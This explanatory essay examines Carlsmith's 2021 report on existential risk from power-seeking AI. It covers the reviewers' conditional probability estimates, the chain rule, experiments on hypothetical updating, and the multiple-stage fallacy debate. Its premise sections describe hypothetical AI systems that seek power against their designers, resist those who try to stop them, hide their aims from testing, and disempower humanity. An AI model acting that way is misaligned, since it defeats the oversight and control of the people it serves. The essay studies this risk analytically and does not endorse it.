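# Conditional scoring and disagreement among reviewers of the 2021 power-seeking AI risk report

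## The six premises, the questionnaire and the published estimates

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) examines the possibility that advanced AI systems will permanently take power away from humans. Carlsmith wrote it as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI, and has since moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He posted the draft on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 April 2021 as *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Open Philanthropy also sent it to reviewers with a questionnaire. Twelve of them let Carlsmith publish their answers, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 range from 0.00002% (one in five million) to above 77%.

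Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any objective, so an agent that makes plans and understands how the world works has a reason to gain power and keep it. If such an agent has objectives its designers did not intend, it will work against the people who try to stop it. He contrasts this with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. He loosely follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization. He leaves out other ways AI might cause one, such as people using obedient systems for terrible ends.

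### What the premises claim

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in Carlsmith's sense but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify unless it uses such plans to choose its own actions.

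Carlsmith deliberately sets the capability threshold low enough to include systems weaker than "human-level AI" or superintelligence, some of which might pose little threat even in large numbers. He asks readers to bear this in mind when they assign probabilities.

Carlsmith calls behavior misaligned when designers did not intend it and the fault lies in the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is only incompetent. If a program that runs an electricity grid cuts off one town during certain storms because of a flaw in its objectives, it is misaligned and perhaps very harmful, but it isn't trying to gain or keep power. A power-seeking misaligned (PS-misaligned) system is disposed to seek power in ways its designers did not intend. It is practically PS-misaligned if it does so on inputs it actually receives. A system that would do so only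 on inputs it never receives counts as practically PS-aligned, so the third premise is harder to satisfy than a casual reader might suppose.

The table below gives the six premises in plain words, under the names from the questionnaire, with Carlsmith's original scores.

| Premise | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith's score | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
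| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | Practically PS-aligned APS systems are much harder to develop than practically PS-misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways with large effects, such as more than $1 trillion of damage in total. | 65% | 14% |
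| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Every score after Timelines is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of a claim assuming that certain other claims are true. The 40% for Disempowerment is Carlsmith's estimate of the probability that humanity loses power by 2070 if the four earlier premises are true, not his estimate of the overall probability.

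The 65% for Timelines comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, informed by other research at Open Philanthropy. He defends it only briefly and invites readers to substitute their own number, though he considers anything below 10% "weirdly confident." The 20% he assigns to Incentives being false mostly covers a world where narrow, specialized systems do the important work and APS systems turn out not to be especially useful. He uses "incentives" in a slightly odd sense, in which there are incentives to build flammable tables if people will buy tables and flammable ones are the only kind anyone can build, even if every buyer would prefer a safer one.

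Carlsmith found the Alignment Difficulty premise harder to estimate. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that never seeks power improperly on any physically possible input. But the premise covers only the inputs a system will actually receive, and it requires a safe system to be much harder to develop than an unsafe one that somebody would still want to deploy. Testing might expose many unsafe systems before deployment, and developers have to worry about regulation and liability. Still, a system might hide its aims, or a careless developer might deploy it despite knowing the risk. He settled on 40%.

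He writes that the probability of High-Impact Failures "goes up a lot" once he assumes Incentives and Alignment Difficulty, because people in that world are probably building dangerous systems that somebody finds tempting to deploy. He leaves a 35% chance that the premise is false, partly because warning shots, which are serious but survivable AI failures, could prompt people to correct course. He also cites limits to what the systems can do and everyone's strong motive to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. By his count, a trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas, so he does not assume that failures on that scale lead to Disempowerment. He gives Catastrophe 95% and says he has not thought about it much.

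Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes in which one of the premises is false, for instance because a developer deploys a dangerous system by accident. His central estimate varies between 1% and 10% with his mood, and setting every premise to the low or high end of its range gives totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that raised his total to above 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the individual premises, so readers can't tell from it which of the six changed.

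Carlsmith warned, as later readers would, that people may find it hard to imagine properly updating on the earlier premises, and may therefore treat the premises as less correlated than they are. As a partial check, he added an appendix with a three-premise version. It also gives about 5%, although he concedes that he had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises.

### What the reviewers had to answer

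Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* consists of twenty questions for reviewers to answer after reading the report. Most are for comments, such as whether the framing makes sense or whether a section is persuasive. Seven are for probabilities, one for each of the six premises and one for the total. According to the instructions, Open Philanthropy wanted only a loose sense of each reviewer's views, and considered even a rough probability better than a word like "plausible." A footnote uses bets to explain what such probabilities mean. For example, someone who thinks Kanye West has less than a 10% chance of being the next president would rather have a bet that pays $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on a particular face than one that pays $10,000 if he is elected.

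The questionnaire makes the conditioning explicit. The Timelines question has no assumptions apart from the 2070 deadline. The Incentives question opens with "By 2070, and conditional on TIMELINES above," and each later question adds another premise. The Catastrophe question lists all five earlier premises by name, in capital letters, before the claim itself. Near the end, the form repeats Carlsmith's six scores and, after every premise except Timelines, marks which earlier ones he had assumed.

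A reviewer who scored Disempowerment as though nothing had yet gone wrong was therefore answering a question that Open Philanthropy did not ask. If any reviewer scored a later premise without fully assuming the earlier ones and working out what they imply, this conditioning failure was in the answers rather than the questions. However, the form lists the premises to assume without giving guidance on the harder task of working out what they imply, and reviewers did not have to describe the assumed world before scoring the next premise.

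The last numerical question asks for the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 "from scenarios where all of 1-6 are true." In symbols, if the premises are numbered in order and the bar means "given":

P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

The factors on the right are the six scores the reviewer has just written down. If the reviewer's answers are consistent, the total equals the product of these scores. Ben Garfinkel wrote that his answers "imply" 0.4%. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, also worked from the scores and got about 0.5%, or about 1.3% with Carlsmith's number for Timelines in place of his own. But the form did not tell reviewers to multiply, and they could also give a total from overall judgment. A stated overall figure, the total listed for each reviewer, therefore need not equal the product of that reviewer's scores.

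Reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own, since the report includes them. Aschenbrenner adopted three of them, for Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures, and for two of these wrote that he would "accept" Carlsmith's figure. A reviewer's score that matches Carlsmith's may therefore not be an independent estimate.

### Who answered, and when

The twelve public reviewers have varied backgrounds but are not a representative sample. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are academic philosophers. Nate Soares was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast AI progress. Garfinkel studies AI governance, and Neel Nanda works on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside neural networks. Leopold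 Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, described himself at the time as "less steeped in the AI debate." The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

Some reviewers already knew the argument when they received the questionnaire. In his April 2021 draft, Carlsmith thanks both Garfinkel and Soares for input at earlier stages, and Garfinkel mentions that he had already encountered many of the report's points in drafts and conversations. A thirteenth reviewer, an academic economist who focuses on AI, declined to make the review public in this format, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have widened the range of published estimates.

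Carlsmith published the collection on 16 December 2021 as *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with his replies inserted in many of the reviews. Ten of the twelve reviews date from that year. Lifland posted *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* in September 2022, and Carlsmith added it to the collection that October, a month before the public release of ChatGPT. He added Levinstein's review in July 2023. Aschenbrenner's review reports his views from July 2021. Early and late reviewers could differ partly because of what they had seen AI do by the time they wrote, most obviously under Timelines. In October 2023 Carlsmith added results from 21 superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, whose work Open Philanthropy had paid for. The scores below don't include theirs.

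The table lists the reviewers from the highest stated overall figure to the lowest, with Carlsmith's original scores for reference. A dash means the reviewer gave no separate score.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares (three premises) | 85% | — | 95%, assuming only Timelines | 95% for the last three premises together | — | — | >77% |
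| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| *Carlsmith, 2021* | *65%* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *5%* |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | — | 2% |
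| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | >99% (unclear) | 50% | — | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (unclear) | <0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Soares's numbers don't match the columns because *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* scores the three-premise version from the appendix, which has no separate Incentives step and combines the last three premises into one. Soares also used his own idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about instead of the APS definition, assuming the two mostly overlap. The ">" is there because he thought 77% was a bit too low.

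Wallace left Catastrophe blank but still gave a total of 2%. Anonymous 2 skipped Alignment Difficulty and mostly gave bounds, which show that the total is tiny but don't allow it to be calculated. The same reviewer's Timelines answer could mean either "above 99%" or "above 0.99%," and Carlsmith suspected that the reviewer had misread the Catastrophe premise. Lifland gave a total of 30%, and roughly 35–40% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route. Forecasts from elsewhere may refer to either quantity, which matters when comparing them with these totals.

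### What the spread could mean

Half of the reviewers' estimates are 2% or lower, and three are 30% or higher. The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Without Thorstad and Anonymous 2, the ratio is much smaller, but Soares's estimate is still almost 200 times Garfinkel's.

Part of the gap between the extremes must come from disagreement about the world. Timelines has no earlier premise, so reviewers can't get it wrong by failing to condition on one. Wallace's 10% and Kokotajlo's 77% seem to reflect different opinions about how fast AI will advance, though the reviewers may also have interpreted the APS definition somewhat differently. But the Timelines scores differ by a factor of about ten at most, if Anonymous 2 meant "above 99%." Most of the gap has to come from the later premises, where a score depends both on what a reviewer believes and on how fully that reviewer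 has assumed the earlier premises.

Thorstad gave Disempowerment 0.5% and Kokotajlo gave it 95%, but the estimates alone don't show why they differ. The two reviewers may have pictured the same damaged world, with misaligned systems already at large, and disagreed because they have different world models (background beliefs about how AI develops and how people and institutions respond). Or one of them may have relied on an impression formed before assuming any damage.

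Reviewers could also read a premise in different ways. Aschenbrenner counted mainly catastrophic forms of disempowerment under the Disempowerment premise, and noted that he would have scored Catastrophe lower if he had included milder forms. Garfinkel was unsure how serious a system's misbehavior had to be before it counted as PS-misaligned, and assumed some minimum. It is unclear how much of the disagreement among the twelve came from different readings of the premises rather than different beliefs about the world.

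## What it means to score a premise given the earlier ones

To tell a conditioning failure from a real difference of belief, it helps to know what a correct conditional score looks like. The rule that lets reviewers multiply such scores is the chain rule of probability. For three claims it is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

If there are 100 equally likely futures, and A is true in 50 of them, B in 40 of those 50, and C in 30 of those 40, the chain rule gives 50/100 × 40/50 × 30/40. The 50s and 40s cancel and leave 30/100, which is the share of futures where all three claims are true. The same cancellation happens with six premises, with any other numbers, and however strongly the premises affect one another, so the chain rule is always valid for true conditional probabilities.

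Replacing P(B | A) with the marginal probability P(B), which is B's share of all 100 futures, can give the wrong product. The two are equal only if A carries no information about B, as with separate tosses of a coin known to be fair. Claims about how a single technology will develop are rarely independent. If the earlier claims make the later ones more likely, the product of the marginals is too low. It can also be too high, for instance if early failures lead people to correct course.

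### A worked example with a hidden fact

Let H be the claim that alignment is deeply hard, with probability 0.4. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps: safety training fails, tests miss the problem, and later repairs fail. Each step has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false. The steps are independent given H, so if we already knew whether H was true, learning that one step had happened would not change the probabilities of the others.

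With nothing assumed, each step has the same probability:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

Multiplying three of these gives 0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 0.074. But the true probability that all three steps happen is

0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.1³ = 0.2916 + 0.0006 ≈ 0.292

This is about four times as high. The chain rule gives the same answer once the second and third scores are correct conditional probabilities.

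| Step | Probability of H before this step | Correct conditional score | Marginal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training fails | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Tests miss the problem | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Later repairs fail | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Product | | 0.292 | 0.074 |

The scores rise because each step that comes true is evidence for H. Safety training fails with a total probability of 0.42, and 0.36 of that comes from cases where H is true. Once training has failed, the probability of H is therefore 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86, and the probability that tests miss the problem is 0.86 × 0.9 + 0.14 × 0.1, or about 0.79. If tests do miss it, the probability of H rises to 0.98 and the last score rises to 0.89. In this example, both failures share H as a cause, and failed training does not itself cause the tests to miss the problem.

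Someone can also update too little or too much. A person who moves each later score halfway from 0.42 to its correct value gets a total of about 0.17. A person who treats H as certain after the first step scores the other two at 0.9 and gets 0.34, which is too high. Assuming a premise means accepting it and raising the probability of whatever it makes more likely, without accepting every pessimistic belief consistent with it.

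The error grows with the number of steps. With six such steps, multiplying the marginals gives about 0.5%, but the true joint probability is about 21%.

Some of Carlsmith's premises are linked more closely than by a shared cause. Disempowerment refers to the power-seeking described in High-Impact Failures, so it can't be true unless that premise is. Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment would fall to around 5% if nothing were assumed, since most of his probability lies in futures without such failures. In the extreme case where no premise can be true unless all the earlier ones are, the marginal probability of each premise is the product of the conditional scores up to and including its own. If Carlsmith had entered those marginal probabilities as his six scores and multiplied them, he would have counted his doubts about Timelines six times and got about 0.003% instead of 5%, without changing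 any of his beliefs about AI.

### Other explanations for a low total

A low total does not by itself show that someone failed to condition. Suppose a second person is fairly optimistic about alignment and gives H a probability of 0.1, but accepts everything else in the example. Conditioning correctly, this person scores the steps at 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82, for a total of 0.074. The first person, who mistakenly scored every step at 0.42, got the same total to three decimal places.

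Their separate scores do distinguish them, since one set rises and the other is flat. This works only because the three steps are equally likely to begin with. Carlsmith's premises are very different claims, so a reviewer could condition properly and still give scores that fall or stay level. The table below lists four explanations that can look like conditioning failure and the evidence each would probably leave.

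| Explanation | Likely trace in the scores | Likely trace in the written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning failure | A later score is close to what the reviewer would give with nothing assumed. | The reasons rely on good news that the earlier premises rule out or make unlikely. |
| Reluctance to give extreme scores | Scores avoid both ends of the scale on all premises, including Timelines. The total rises if the reviewer scores fewer, broader premises. | The reviewer describes a premise as almost certain but gives it 80%, or appeals to general caution. |
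| Misreading a premise | One score is out of line with the rest, and a neighboring score may make up for it. | The reviewer restates the premise in a way that differs from the report's definition. |
| Catastrophes that the premises leave out | The product is lower than the reviewer's probability of catastrophe by any route, though every conditional score may be sound. | The reviewer describes a route to catastrophe in which at least one premise is false. |
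| Conditioning correctly from a different world model | A later score may be low, but it would change if the reviewer dropped the earlier assumptions and those assumptions were informative. | The reasons start from the assumed world and explain why things would still go well, or badly, from there. |

Reluctance to give extreme scores can by itself make the total much too low. If six premises each deserve 95%, their product is about 74%, but a reviewer who never goes above 80% can't get past about 26%. Carlsmith raises this worry about his own method, noting that each added premise will tend to lower the total if people hesitate to call anything very likely. This reluctance is easy to confuse with a failure to condition on earlier premises, because both keep later scores too low. The Timelines score helps to separate them, since a reviewer assumes nothing there except the deadline. But a moderate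 Timelines score may also be what the reviewer actually believes, so the whole set of scores is better evidence than any one of them.

Carlsmith calls estimates based on his premises lower bounds because the premises leave out some catastrophes. Lifland's review gives separate estimates of 30% for the six-premise route and roughly 35–40% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route. Comparing Lifland's 30% with someone else's figure for all routes could suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist.

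The hardest part is telling whether a reviewer failed to assume the earlier premises or assumed them and has a different view of how the world works. The best evidence would be two scores from the same reviewer for the same premise, one with the earlier premises assumed and one without. Identical scores would need an explanation, because they imply that the earlier premises carry no information about the later one. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers only for the conditional score, so we have to rely mostly on their written reasons. Suppose a reviewer gives Disempowerment a low score because "developers will probably find alignment manageable." That reason conflicts with Alignment Difficulty, which the reviewer is supposed to have assumed. If the reason is instead that governments would shut down the offending systems after a trillion dollars of damage, the reviewer is describing the assumed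 world, and any disagreement is about how governments would respond.

Even this test isn't conclusive. A reviewer could condition carefully and then mention only the most general reason for optimism in a short comment. More than one explanation can also apply to the same score.

### Supposing something and learning it

Reviewers had not seen the later premises come true when they filled in the questionnaire, so they had to suppose these were true. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* is a blog post about the alleged error of reaching too low a probability by multiplying many moderate scores. It quotes a warning, much like Carlsmith's, that people find it hard to update far enough on something purely hypothetical. Psychologists and economists have tested whether this is true.

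Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, compared supposing with learning in three experiments on Princeton undergraduates. In the third, 60 students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won or lost a swing state in the 1992 presidential election. Some first watched the experimenter look up the true result in another state. Others only supposed that result, and a control group heard nothing about another state. Students who learned the result in one state gave, on average, a 64% chance of the same result in the second. Those who only supposed it gave 53%, close to the control group's 51%.

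The example suits the question because results in different states have shared causes, such as a candidate's national popularity. In 60% of the pairs that the students saw, Clinton won both states or lost both. The students who learned a result seem to have used this connection. Those who supposed a result made almost no use of it, and their squared error was about the same as if they had answered 50% every time.

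The other two experiments used cards, so there was a correct answer. In each, the experimenter showed 40 students decks of 20 cards, and the students then estimated, for example, the chance that a card with a green square also had a picture of a dog. Students who saw the green square missed the true probability by an average of 9 percentage points in one experiment and 13 in the other. Students who only supposed the card had one missed by 16 and 21 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to imagine what they would think if they really believed the supposed fact.

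A larger experiment had a similar result. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, recruited people in Britain online and analyzed the answers of 450 who had passed a check on the instructions. A computer picked one of two bags with different mixes of blue and orange balls and drew a ball from it. Participants estimated the probability that the computer had picked each bag. Those who saw the ball's color were off by 7.2 percentage points on average, and those who had to suppose one color before seeing it were off by 4 points more.

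They also drew weaker conclusions from the evidence. Taking the fitted averages at face value, a ball that should have multiplied the odds on a bag by ten multiplied them by about six when people saw its color and by about four when they supposed it. Hypothetical thinking did more harm when the evidence was stronger, so it may be a particular problem for premises that should change a reviewer's mind a lot. Before the experiment, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists to compare judgments made after seeing a ball with judgments made in advance for both possible colors. Only one predicted that judging in advance would make people less accurate.

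People who judged both colors side by side did better than people who supposed only one, but only if the two colors were equally informative. Open Philanthropy's form was closer to the one-color version. It asked reviewers to score each premise supposing the previous one was true, but didn't ask them to score it supposing the previous one was false.

Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2014) used real events whose outcomes nobody yet knew, which are closer to AI forecasting than cards and colored balls are. The events included a nuclear terrorist attack in the next decade and a substantial fall in terrorism over the same period. The 43 online participants estimated the probability of each event alone and then assuming the other occurred. The conditional estimate was within the range expected from a small adjustment to the estimate for the event alone on 63% of trials, and within the range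 expected from Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, on 41%. Some estimates fit both.

For half of the pairs, a separate group of judges had said that the first event would make the second more likely. But participants gave the second event an average probability of 39% when assuming the first and 43% when assuming nothing. This suggests that asking people to assume something doesn't guarantee that they will update much on it. It doesn't clearly show that they updated in the wrong direction, because, as Khemlani and colleagues acknowledge, participants may have disagreed with the judges about some pairs.

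### Missing the shared cause

Fox and Levav, in *Partition–Edit–Count*, give one account of how people go wrong. They find that people typically divide the possibilities into cases, cross out those that the new information excludes and count the rest as equally likely. This method would miss the main effect in the hidden-fact example. Failed safety training makes H much more likely but rules out neither H nor its opposite, so there is nothing to cross out.

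*Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) mathematically models people who reason only a few steps from what they know and draw no conclusions from anything hypothetical. Such people treat connected events as if they were independent. In one example, two bidders compete in an auction for an object whose value to both depends on what each privately knows. Winning with a low bid suggests that the other bidder had bad news about the object. A bidder who can't reason from a hypothetical win misses this and may overpay.

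Under the model, someone in the hidden-fact example could see that failed training makes H more likely but not adjust their estimate for the tests. Similarly, a reviewer might write that alignment must be very hard in the assumed world but leave their score for Disempowerment unchanged. The reviewer's comments could therefore seem to account for the earlier premises better than the scores do.

Experiments with money at stake have found similar mistakes. In three experiments reported in *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching*, Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman (2024) gave people school application problems. In some problems, all schools ranked applicants by a common priority, so rejection by one school made rejection by the others more likely. In others, schools assessed applicants independently. With the common priority, participants applied too aggressively and left out attractive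 safety schools, as one would expect if they underestimated the chance of being rejected everywhere.

Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, studied voting. A vote matters only if it changes the result, so a voter should consider what the other votes must be in that case and what can be inferred from them. Depending on the feedback they got, 50% to 80% of participants failed to vote optimally, mainly because they had difficulty learning from a hypothetical event. In an earlier draft, Esponda and Vespa (2012) reported that the mistake persisted despite experience and hints.

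These participants were mostly students or members of the public, often answering within seconds. Carlsmith's reviewers had a long report to read and time to think, and several of them forecast or study probability for a living. The experiments make it plausible that some low scores came from failing to condition on the earlier premises, but they don't show whether any particular reviewer made this mistake or how often experts make it.

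### Overrating conjunctions

People also make the opposite error when they judge a conjunction (a claim that several things are all true) as a whole. In the best-known example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of activism. In the version recounted in *A Unified Theory of Human Judgements and Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, 85% of participants thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely than the second, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

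Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured the size of the error in a task where the correct answer was known. Twenty-nine students at the University of Basel, most of whom had taken a statistics course, watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes. They then estimated the chance of drawing particular kinds of marbles from two boxes at once. Their estimates were 18 percentage points too high on average, and about half were higher than the student's own estimate for one of the two draws alone. After a second round of sampling, the students ranked the combinations more accurately but still overestimated their probabilities by 17 points.

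According to Nilsson and colleagues, most participants seemed to average the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one, instead of multiplying them. If two independent draws have chances of 50% and 80%, the chance of both is 40%, but an average with four-fifths of the weight on the lower number is 56%. In a second experiment, participants overestimated less when memory aids showed them the separate probabilities.

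People make this error about possible real-world events as well as about marbles. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, asked 39 people about 16 pairs of such events. On average, participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would adopt open borders and a 46% chance that it would make English its official language, but a 26% chance that it would do both. On 56% of trials, a participant's three estimates could not all be right.

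On another 28% of trials, participants multiplied the two separate probabilities, even though the events were not independent. The researchers' 2014 paper reports a follow-up with 42 people that used a looser test for multiplication. Participants multiplied more often if they had already written down both separate probabilities (42% of trials) than if they judged the conjunction first (25%).

The questionnaire also asked for the separate scores before the total. If some of those scores are closer to marginal probabilities than conditional ones, multiplying them will usually give too low a total, while a reviewer who ignores them and judges the whole story directly may give too high a total. So when a reviewer's overall judgment is well above the product of the six scores, either number could be wrong.

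## The charge that multiplying six steps biases the answer low

Within days of the draft's release, a critic suggested that Carlsmith's method had pushed his estimate down. The name for this alleged error, the multiple-stage fallacy, comes from an earlier argument about Donald Trump.

### From Trump's nomination to Carlsmith's draft

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. They ran from an early "free-for-all" through the first primaries to "delegate accumulation" and an "endgame" at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or a little under 2%. A month later he had raised his estimate to about 5%, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge* (2016), and Trump went on to win the nomination.

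Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticized the estimate on Facebook in March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's scores implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put that chance at 74%. Yudkowsky granted that a low estimate in 2015 might not have been crazy, but he objected to how Silver had scored the later stages. He thought Silver had probably imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have imagined a Trump who had just beaten expectations four times.

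Yudkowsky describes three errors, of which only the first is a conditioning failure. First, people multiply probabilities that don't assume the earlier stages happened, or they assume those stages but update too little. Second, they overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so some of the stages on their list aren't necessary. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so a longer list gives a lower product.

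The Trump case is weaker evidence of conditioning failure than it looks. By March 2016, bettors knew Trump's margins, his delegate count and his remaining rivals. Silver's 25% had to cover every way Trump might have passed four stages, including narrowly. Some of the gap between 25% and 74% could come from the bettors' extra information.

Silver's own explanation was different. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, the election analyst Wang (2016) discusses Silver's admission that he had "acted like a pundit" and had not built a real statistical model. Silver also thought that his starting estimate should have been 10–12%. Spread evenly over six stages, 10–12% is about 70% per stage instead of 50%, and a forecaster can set these probabilities too low even when conditioning each stage on the earlier ones.

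Yudkowsky didn't think overlooked alternatives mattered much in this case. But *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight. The sixth stage was therefore not a separate obstacle in the end.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that he had conditioned every step on the earlier ones and had said so in a footnote. He thought it fairly unlikely, for example, that running a revived mind on a computer would cost too much, because a society that had reached that step would probably have cheap computing. He admitted that an early version had so many "other" categories that they alone implied a 75% chance of failure, a mistake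 he later corrected.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that Kaufman had probably still updated too little. If freezing and storage go well despite low odds, there is probably a reason, such as cryonics having become large and successful, which would also reduce most of the remaining risks. Someone estimating the steps one at a time could easily miss a shared cause like this, even while trying to condition on each one.

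Kaufman also defended the method itself. Businesses often estimate what share of visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, which he said works much better than guessing the final rate. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, constantly broke questions down this way. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues instead that the approach gives systematically low answers to questions such as whether AI will take over. Yudkowsky's two examples can't settle how the method performs on average, and Kaufman asked readers for more examples of success or failure.

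Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, made this charge against Carlsmith's draft in April 2021. He pointed out that a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 meant 95% confidence that there would be none, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence." He first guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy explained the difference between their estimates. He also argued that if a catastrophe is coming, careful study shouldn't leave someone 94% confident that it isn't.

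Carlsmith answered with the example of Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. We should doubt Bob's next prediction, even if it turns out to be right. Another commenter on the draft added that most events as specific as an AI takeover never happen. A takeover requires that people can build systems capable of it, that they choose to, and that the systems then turn on them even though everyone has reasons to prevent it. The commenter thought that multiplying steps does give too low an answer when capable people are working toward the outcome, because their skill helps at every step. That applies more to a presidential campaign than to a catastrophe almost nobody wants.

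### Moderate scores and long lists

Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their overall probability will end up around 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, for six steps and 1 in 8, or 12.5%, for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

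Carlsmith's scores don't fit this pattern very well. His six scores have a geometric mean of 61%, meaning that six scores of 61% would give the same product. In his three-premise version he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, which have a geometric mean of only 36%. If his scores had drifted toward 50% regardless of the premise, these three would have multiplied to about 12.5%, but they multiply to 4.6%.

That is slightly below the 5.1% from six premises, although it should be at least as high, because any future in which all six are true also satisfies the shorter list. The difference is small enough to be rounding. However, Carlsmith tried to keep the two versions consistent, so their agreement doesn't show that he would have reached 5% if he had started with three premises.

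Soares also argues more generally that, as the stages come true, the later conditional scores should become so extreme that splitting the remaining story into more stages can't lower the total any further. Carlsmith gave Disempowerment 40%. Someone who split it into four steps with equal conditional scores would need about 80% for each to keep the same total. Giving each step 60% would bring the total down to 13%.

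The effect can be large even when every score is high. In an example from *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a LessWrong forum discussion, someone splits a claim with a true probability of 90% into 24 steps. If the steps get equal scores, each must be about 99.6% for the product to be 90%. If each score were 95%, the product would be 29%.

According to Soares, later scores should rise because the stages probably have a shared cause. He adds that events can depart from any story told in advance at many points. If they follow the first one or two stages anyway, the person who chose the stages probably understood something about how events would unfold, and we should trust the rest of the story more. Carlsmith agreed with this argument, but he and Soares differed over how much it should change the numbers.

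### Soares's test on himself

Soares suspected that he would get a lower total from six premises than from three, and he tried it. His scores are below.

| Premise | Three-premise version | Six-premise version |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 85% | 85% |
| Incentives | — | 100% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 95% | 90% |
| High-Impact Failures | 95% for the last three together | 95% |
| Disempowerment | (included above) | 95% |
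| Catastrophe | (included above) | 100% |
| Total | 77% | 69% |

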